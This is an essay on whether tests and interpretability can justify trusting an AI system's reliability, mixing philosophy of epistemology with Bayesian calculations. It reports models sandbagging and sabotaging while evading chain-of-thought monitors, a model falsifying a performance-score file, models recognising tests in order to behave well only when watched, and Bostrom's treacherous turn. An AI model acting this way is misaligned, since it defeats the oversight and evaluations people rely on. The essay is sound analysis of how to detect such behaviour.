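Some outputs can't be checked against the facts. *When is explainable AI useful?* (2025) distinguishes outputs that people can verify independently, such as moves that help to win a game, from those they can't, such as a choice of the best item in some category. A cook who follows a system's recipe knows whether she liked the dinner, but an employer who asks a system for the best of 500 applicants hires one and never finds out how the other 499 would have done.

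Duede doubts that a record of successes is enough even where people can check the answers. Models that do equally well on the same test can behave very differently in use, as with Dalla Riva's text predictors. He also points out that in many domains, events that look very improbable are quite common, so a test may include few of the strange cases that matter. If researchers could see how each model worked, they could discard the ones that had learned the wrong thing. Since they can't see this, he concludes that test performance alone doesn't justify belief in a model's reliability. He still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but on grounds different from those for trusting a thermometer or a human expert.

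His argument depends on what R covers. Suppose a hospital draws 2,000 scans at random from the cases it will actually treat, and the system gets 1,900 of them right. The hospital can be confident that the system's success rate on such cases is within about one percentage point of 95%, regardless of how the system works or how strange some of the scans are. Rare cases matter more if a few errors would do enormous harm, because a success rate counts all errors equally. The calculation also doesn't apply to scans from a new scanner introduced next year. Opacity is therefore a much smaller obstacle to knowing that a system works under present conditions than to knowing that it would work under new ones.

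People are opaque too. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that critics of AI in science overlook how similar human and AI opacity are, and he rejects the view that nobody can take proper responsibility for an opaque system's results. A radiologist can't tell us exactly how she recognises a tumour, yet we rely on her. But we have long experience of how radiologists fail, for instance when they are tired, and that experience may not apply to a machine.

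### Evidence from outside the algorithm

Durán's computational reliabilism is a fuller account of how people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without examining its internals. In epistemology, reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On Durán's version, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it would produce true outputs most of the time over an appropriate range of cases, which requires more than a good record so far.

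People recognise a reliable algorithm by what he calls reliability indicators, which are the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social processes by which a community comes to accept it. Similarly, he says, we trust a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking for, and other scientists can accept or reject what the users report.

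One of Durán's examples shows why accuracy is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored about 0.95 out of 1 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal because of their face. Inspecting the network would not have provided one, since it would have shown only which facial features the network used.

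The case is a reason not to expect too much from either test scores or seeing inside a system. The missing evidence concerned the relation between faces and crime, so it had to come from outside the network.

Durán's indicators belong in K, and a good list of them would help an assessor decide what to ask for. His definition is less helpful for estimating P(R | T and K). It makes a belief justified if the algorithm is in fact reliable, but someone estimating the probability of R doesn't yet know whether it is.

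### Can testing ever establish alignment?

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks that no evidence could show that a language model has the aims its developers intend. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American, he compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both rules fit all data collected before then. That date has now passed, but the same argument works with a later one, and Arvan says there are always infinitely many misaligned rules that fit everything researchers have observed.

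This is another counting argument, and again the number of possibilities doesn't settle their probability. Suppose we give a probability of 1/2 to the rule of always telling the truth, 1/4 to the rule of lying from the first year, 1/8 to lying from the second, 1/16 to lying from the third, and so on. There are infinitely many deceptive rules, but their probabilities add up to only 1/2. If the model tells the truth for two years, the probability that it always will rises to 0.8, and after five years it is about 0.97.

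Arvan could ask what justifies those weights, since other weights would give a different result. That is a fair question, but it applies to every prediction. For example, all our observations of a bridge are consistent with it standing until next Tuesday and then collapsing for no reason. Arvan thinks we should control AI as we control people, with police, armies and social practices that reward good behaviour. Those methods work only if we can predict how people will respond to rewards and threats, and our observations of human behaviour also fit infinitely many rules.

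Arvan's argument is stronger when power, rather than a date, triggers the change. No language model has had power over humanity, so no test has shown what one would do with it. Years of truthful answers would rule out a change at an early date, but they would not rule out any rule of the form "tell the truth until nobody can stop you". If R covers such conditions, its probability has to rest on extrapolation from weaker tests, the training history, or what researchers can find inside the model. Arvan denies that looking inside the model can help, because interpretations of a network's workings also rest on limited observations. But two models that behave identically in every test can differ internally, and observing their internal activity might then tell them apart.

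### Reading words that a model does not say

Researchers at Anthropic published a method for making such observations in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, h. For each layer they calculate:

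J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h_final is the model's state at the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h would alter h_final, and they average it over 1,000 samples of text. Multiplying the model's current state by J, then converting the result into word scores as the model normally does with h_final, gives a ranked list of words. The state generally disposes the model to say these words, now or later, whether or not it says them on this occasion.

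Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of whether the words the lens shows affect the model's answers. When the company's model Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens shows it partway through. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6, so the pattern was part of how the model reached its answer. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanation for outside readers, reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download.

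The method has also found signs of hidden aims. The researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, where its output could look unremarkable, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the lens at the start of its responses. No such words appeared for an unmodified model. During a check of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, "manipulation" appeared as the model wrote false values into a file of performance scores. The lens can also show a model recognising that it is being tested, which raises a separate doubt about the test results.

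These findings add to K, but a reading that shows no problem is hard to interpret. The patterns that the lens picks out account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in these patterns, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French, but still continued it in fluent Spanish when asked. Well-practised skills can bypass the patterns, so well-practised misbehaviour might too. The lens can also identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its readings are unintelligible. Gurnee and colleagues say they are not comfortable claiming that monitoring these patterns is sufficient.

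The effect of a clean reading depends heavily on how often the lens detects hidden aims. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% probability that a model has a hidden aim, and the lens raises a false alarm for 5% of models without one. If it detects 90% of hidden aims, a clean reading lowers her probability to about 1%. If it detects none, a clean reading raises it to slightly over 10%. Researchers can measure the detection rate on models they have trained to misbehave, but nobody knows whether hidden aims that arose by accident would be as easy to detect.

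### A better record and less visible reasoning

An older way to learn how a model reached its answer is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they reply. Developers check this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more detailed document, also released with the model, in which OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial".

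OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. If those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, the two findings are hard to separate. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and received 80 flags, and Astra received 40. Astra may have misbehaved 50 times while the monitors still caught 80% of cases, or 100 times while they caught only 40%.

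OpenAI has some reason to prefer the first explanation. Its other alignment tests also favoured Astra, and the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. A reasonable assessor could therefore raise her probability that Astra stays within its authorised limits while regarding the new figure as less secure than the old one. OpenAI says the results show the need for ways to audit alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

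The trend may continue. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so lets the model do more computation before it writes anything. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps at all, though they didn't claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

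### Opacity in the assessor and in humanity's evidence

No system would be opaque to an ideal reasoner who had all its parameters. Humans can't do the calculations, so each view about whose knowledge counts has to account for this limit.

On the competent-assessor view, opacity limits the assessor's competence, at least if we hold her to a human standard. But human competence changes. Since July 2026, we might reasonably expect an assessor who has access to a model's internals and is looking for hidden aims to know about the J-lens. The probability she would assign can therefore change because evaluators have a new skill, even though the model and its test records are the same.

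On the collective-evidence view, humanity's evidence at a given date, K(t), includes the fact that nobody can explain how a certain system reaches its answers, along with any partial explanations. The system's parameters are stored on the developer's computers, as OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach was before anyone had read it. If humanity's evidence included everything that follows from the parameters, R would already be settled. Defenders of the view should therefore count what people have worked out from the parameters, but not what they could work out only with unlimited time.

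On the own-evidence view, opacity comes in degrees and differs between decision-makers. A developer can run the J-lens on its own model and read its chain of thought. A hospital that uses the same model over the internet may be able to do neither, so some of what it doesn't know is simply information the developer hasn't shared.

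## Whether test results may be counted in the background knowledge

Most of a developer's evidence for R is usually a record of tests, however much the developer can see inside the system. Plantinga rejects the corresponding evidence for human minds, such as our success in science, as circular. If an AI system's test record also had to be excluded from K, nothing could raise a low probability of R given the training history T. People can usually interpret the record without that circularity, but it may still be very weak evidence if an unreliable system would probably have produced the same record.

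### From a low probability to a defeater

Plantinga needs a step from "R is improbable given N and E" to "anyone who sees this, and accepts N and E, has a defeater for R". He supports it with analogies. A woman has a defeater for R, he says, if she believes that an evil demon made her and enjoys making creatures whose beliefs are mostly false. Likewise, someone who learns that she has taken XX, a hypothetical drug that makes 95% of the people who take it unreliable, should apparently give R a probability of 0.05.

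Merricks doubts that these analogies support the step. He points out that we often rightly believe things that are very improbable given something else we know. He illustrates this with a poker hand, as Fitelson and Sober did with a single card. Plantinga agrees that a low conditional probability does not always produce a defeater. Merricks replies that Plantinga must therefore explain why it does so for R.

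Merricks accepts that we shouldn't believe the imaginary creatures on another planet are reliable, but only because we have no evidence about them, not because something has defeated a belief we already held. For their case to resemble the naturalist's own, we would have to start with good reason to trust them, perhaps because we had lived among them. If we then learned that they had evolved without guidance, it is far from obvious that we should stop trusting them.

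The demon is a poor analogy too, because all its creatures are unreliable. A woman who thinks it made her can deduce that R is false, whereas a naturalist who accepts Plantinga's estimate believes only that unguided evolution was unlikely to produce reliable minds. Merricks imagines learning that his brother was made by a less thorough demon, whose creatures are probably unreliable. Having grown up with his brother and seen that his mind works, he would conclude that his brother is reliable even though this was unlikely.

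He says the same about a telephone he has used for years without trouble. If he learned that nearly all phones from that manufacturer were unreliable, he would think he had been lucky, and the news would not at all defeat his belief that his own phone is reliable.

Whether news about a thing's origin defeats our trust in it depends on how much other evidence we have. Suppose a phone's owner learns that only 2% of the manufacturer's phones are reliable, where a reliable phone connects 99% of calls and an unreliable one connects half. If he has made twenty calls and all of them connected, the probability that his phone is reliable is still above 0.999. If he has made only three, all successful, the probability is about 0.14, and he should stop trusting it.

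Merricks thinks Plantinga's best hope is a general principle about when improbability defeats a belief, perhaps one that gives special importance to facts about origins. He admits he could not find a plausible principle of this kind. The telephone example seems to rule out the simplest version, since who made the telephone is a fact about its origin.

*Does Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism work?* (2009) makes the related point that a naturalist may come to think P(R | N and E) is inscrutable without getting an undefeated defeater for R, if she originally believed R on other grounds. Such grounds could come from the philosopher Richard Swinburne's principle of credulity, which holds that things are probably as they seem to a person unless she has a special reason to think otherwise. Plantinga could answer that accepting N and E gives her such a reason, so the principle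 alone does not show who is right.

With an AI system, the other grounds are easier to identify. A hospital that has checked a diagnostic system's answers for years is in much the same position as Merricks with his phone. If the hospital learns that similar training usually produces bad systems, it should lower its probability for R, but perhaps only slightly.

### Sam and the twenty scientists

Unlike Merricks, who can judge the phone with his own ears, a woman who has taken XX has to judge her mind by using it. William Talbott argued that even she could regain her trust in R. In his example, twenty scientists take the drug, and exactly one has a gene that blocks it. To Helen, one of the scientists, the others seem to be acting as if there were pink elephants in the room and as if they had forgotten their chemistry, while her own experiences and memories seem to fit together. Talbott thinks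 this gives her good evidence that she has the gene.

In *It's No Illusion!*, Plantinga considers Sam instead of Helen. We learn that Sam has taken XX, and then that his experiences and beliefs seem coherent to him. Plantinga thinks we still shouldn't trust Sam, because seriously deluded people often have coherent beliefs, and he concludes that Helen shouldn't trust herself either.

Suppose all reliable minds seem coherent to their owners. If 90% of unreliable minds do too, learning that Sam's mind seems coherent to him raises the probability that he is reliable from 0.05 to about 0.055. If only 10% of them do, the probability rises to about 0.34. Plantinga says the share of unreliable minds that seem coherent to their owners is either inscrutable or not far from one half, and one half would give a probability of about 0.095. So he is right that this evidence gives Sam little reason to think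 he is reliable, though it gives him some.

But Plantinga considers only how things seem to Sam. A doctor who had not taken the drug could show Sam an eye chart, give him some sums and ask him what he had for breakfast. If he kept answering correctly, she would soon have good reason to think he was one of the lucky 5%. Helen could try the same tests on herself, but she would have to trust her own reading of the results. She can't use her record as evidence because she is the one reading it, and that gives nobody else a reason to ignore it. The people who test an AI system are in the same position as the doctor.

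As Roeber (2009) explains in *Does the Theist Have an Epistemic Advantage over the Atheist?*, Plantinga concedes that a naturalist whose mind works properly would go on believing that her cognitive faculties are reliable (R), because people can't think without that belief. He claims only that she would withhold it if her mind aimed solely at truth. This complication doesn't arise for AI, because nobody needs to believe that a chatbot is reliable in order to think. An assessor can therefore suspend that belief and wait for the evidence.

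Plantinga also accepts that the right information can prevent a defeater from arising. In another of Talbott's examples, a man learns that as a child he was exposed to a substance that destroys reliability, but that he and all the other children received a cure. Plantinga agrees that this man can keep believing R, but adds that naturalists have heard of no cure. An AI developer might be able to report one, for example by disclosing that a certain kind of training tends to make systems flatter their users and that further training removed the habit in its system. The developer will usually have established this by testing the system.

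### What one pass is worth

Suppose that the probability of R given the training history is 0.10, and that the system then passes a test. Let a be the probability that a reliable system passes, and b the probability that an unreliable one does. By Bayes' theorem:

P(R | pass and T) = 0.10 × a / (0.10 × a + 0.90 × b)

If reliable systems pass the test 99% of the time and unreliable systems pass 1% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system is reliable from 0.10 to 0.92. If unreliable systems pass 60% of the time, because they recognise tests and behave well during them, a pass raises it only to 0.15.

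Suppose an unreliable system recognises a share h of tests, and passes all of those and 1% of the others. Then b = h + 0.01 × (1 − h).

| Share of tests that unreliable systems recognise | Share that they pass | Probability of R after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Even occasional recognition makes a pass much weaker evidence of reliability. The probability of R after a pass drops from 0.92 to 0.35 as the share of recognised tests rises from zero to a fifth, and further increases lower it much less. A failure remains informative at every share. If unreliable systems pass 60% of the time and reliable ones 99%, a single failure lowers the probability of R from 0.10 to about 0.003.

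Whether running more tests helps depends on how the ability to recognise tests is spread among unreliable systems. If every unreliable system recognises a random 60% of tests, ten passes in a row raise the probability of R to about 0.94, because an unreliable system would probably have failed to recognise at least one of them. If instead 60% of unreliable systems recognise every test and the rest recognise none, ten passes leave the probability at about 0.14. This is slightly below its value after one pass, because the unreliable systems that recognise tests never fail and even a reliable one occasionally does. Both assumptions predict the same pass rate on a single test, so a tester cannot use that rate to tell whether ten tests would be worth running.

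### How often models recognise tests

Models' own comments provide some evidence about h. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that a model's recognition of tests had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger rise, from 20% to 80%, that Anthropic found over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also cites a finding that, during training aimed only at greater capability, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how people would evaluate it. Developers may therefore make tests less informative without meaning to.

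The figures for Sonnet 4.5 count only cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test, so they could miss many cases in which it recognized a test without saying so. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but Li and colleagues note that these models don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of being tested. OpenAI found that Astra reveals less in its written reasoning, and such models may also mention tests less often.

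Li and colleagues directly measured how well models recognise tests. They gave twelve models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. A transcript's score was the share of a model's answers that identified it as a test. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The twelve models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

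Some of this success may have come from recognising a writing style. In a separate comparison, every model judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and still affected them after the researchers had other models rewrite up to nine of the final messages. The researchers recommend using real conversations written by the same family of models as the one under test, and offer a statistical correction for testers who have none.

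The 0.89 cannot simply replace h in the formula, because it measures how well a model ranks transcripts, not the share of tests it recognises. Li and colleagues also asked the question outright, and say they did not measure how often models consider it unprompted. Finally, h concerns only unreliable systems, and nobody had sorted these twelve models into reliable and unreliable ones.

To affect b, recognition must also change what a system does. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed models' behaviour on safety tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by Deckenbach and colleagues that models may behave more safely if they have learned about evaluations in training, even when they never mention being in one. But Li and colleagues also point out that a model may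 behave badly because it thinks that actions in a simulation have no consequences. A reliable system could then fail, which would lower a and make failures less informative as well.

Developers can check for signs that a model distinguishes their tests from ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam produces text stating that it is in a test during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. The rates were similar, except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. This is mildly reassuring about the other tests, but according to the report, a model may still be aware of a test when its output doesn't mention one.

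In the work on a model organism (a model deliberately given a known trait so that researchers can study it), training made the model produce a marker when it believed it was being tested, but discouraged it from mentioning this in its reasoning. Anyone who read only the reasoning would therefore underestimate how often the model recognised tests.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using a model's internal activity, and warns that models may readily identify current deception tests as artificial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar internal distinction in all six models it examined.

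Such signals may help testers reduce h. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, only when it classified its situation as a test. When they shifted its internal state towards the pattern for real use, it added fewer hints. A tester could do the same to a new system and rerun a safety test. If this cut the pass rate of unreliable systems from 60% to 20%, a pass would raise the probability of R from 0.10 to about 0.35 instead of 0.15. As with the J-lens, though, a method that works on a deliberately trained trait may not work on one that arose by accident.

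### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). He considers the proposal to keep a powerful AI system in a closed environment and release it only after it has behaved well in many tests. He replies that a sufficiently intelligent system with hostile aims would behave well until people could no longer stop it and then turn on them, which he calls a treacherous turn.

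Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this reply with a move in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that a perfectly good and powerful God would not allow pointless suffering, and that some suffering seems to have no point, such as when a deer dies unseen in a forest fire. Sceptical theists answer that God could have reasons beyond our understanding, so we can't infer that suffering is pointless just because it seems so to us. Bostrom similarly denies that we can infer that a system is safe just because it seems safe. Both he and the sceptical theists defend a claim about a superior intelligence by appealing to our limited ability to understand it.

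Critics say sceptical theism has absurd consequences. If a child's agony may serve some unknown greater good, it becomes unclear whether a passer-by should help. Danaher sees two possible lessons for AI. We might conclude that Bostrom's reasoning is absurd, because it would make us wonder whether IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson was hiding its real intelligence. Danaher compares this worry to Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which we rightly ignore in practice. Or we might accept the reasoning, and then we should worry much more than Bostrom seems to and stop all AI research. Danaher leaves the choice open and asks what standard of possibility people in the debate should use.

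The formula for a pass suggests that we can avoid both conclusions. Bostrom's argument is about b, the probability that an unreliable system passes, which differs greatly between systems, whereas Hume's doubt applies equally to the sun, a bridge and a toaster. Watson would have needed abilities that nobody had reason to think it possessed to deceive its testers, so the possibility of deception was no reason to raise b. For a system that often recognises tests and can plan ahead, b could be much higher.

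A high b does not show that R is improbable. If the probability of R were 0.90 before a test that unreliable systems pass 60% of the time, a pass would raise it to about 0.94. Even if every unreliable system passed, the probability would stay at roughly 0.90. A treacherous turn can therefore take away the support tests provide, but someone who wants to stop all research on these grounds needs a separate argument that R was improbable to begin with.

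Bostrom could reply that testers may not know how good a system is at deception. A system might fail the harder tests to seem less capable, or disguise its thoughts because it expects people to inspect them. He allows for a brief period before a system has thought of deceiving anyone, but says that it could quickly hide the fact that it had. If b is unknown and might be close to 1, an inscrutable P(R | T) may remain inscrutable however many tests the system passes.

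Danaher thinks that scepticism about such a system is in one respect easier to defend than scepticism about God. According to theists, God made the whole world, so everything we experience is some evidence of his intentions, whereas testers see what an AI system does only in a contrived environment. On the other hand, testers can copy an AI system, alter the copies and look inside them. They can therefore repeat an experiment with the system's awareness of it switched off, which nobody can do with God.

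People who appeal to scepticism about a superior mind can also undermine their own arguments. Roeber argues that atheists can turn sceptical theism against theism in roughly the way that Plantinga uses evolution against naturalism. If we can't tell what reasons God might have for allowing evil, it is hard to see how a theist could be confident that God has no reason to give us unreliable minds. Likewise, anyone who says that a superintelligence's plans are beyond us will struggle to explain why it would probably be dangerous. Bostrom doesn't need such a strong claim. He argues that certain steps, such as acquiring resources and hiding hostile aims until resistance is useless, would help with a wide range of goals. This is a prediction about the system's behaviour, so he can't also hold that its behaviour is wholly unpredictable.

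### When AI systems mark the tests

The doctor who examines Sam can observe him directly, but people who test AI systems often have too many outputs to read, so they ask other AI systems to judge them. Beam's developers used the model GLM-5.3-Flash to find the responses in which Beam said it was in a test. Li and colleagues asked models to classify transcripts, and they acknowledge that this method assumes the models answer honestly. A model that hides its awareness of tests might also deny recognising the transcripts, which would lead Li and colleagues to underestimate its ability to recognise tests.

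Anthropic's September 2026 index of how far it has automated its own AI research depends on ratings by its own models. Readers can trust the index only as far as they can trust Claude to rate Claude's work, even though the index doesn't measure R. If the models rate their own work too highly, the index will be too high. Someone who cited it as evidence that Claude is reliable would be relying on Claude's own judgment, much as Plantinga's naturalist at the laboratory relies on the faculties she has come to check.

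A lenient marker has the same effect on the formula as a system that recognises tests. Suppose unreliable systems really pass 1% of the time, but the AI marker misses 30% of failures. It will then report a pass for about 31% of unreliable systems, and a reported pass will raise the probability of R from 0.10 to only about 0.26.

People can often get out of this circle by checking some of the marks. Suppose that an AI marker approves 9,500 of 10,000 answers. If people examine a random 300 of the approved answers and find 15 wrong, they can estimate that about 475 of the 9,500 are wrong, without trusting the marker. They should draw the sample only after the marking is complete, so that the marker can't take special care over the answers people will check, even if it would recognise a test of its own work.

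This solution requires people who can tell whether an answer is right. An engineer can rerun a short program, but she may not know whether a long research plan is sound, or how much an AI system contributed to a colleague's discovery. For such work, people can check the marker only on easier cases and assume that it makes similar mistakes on harder ones.
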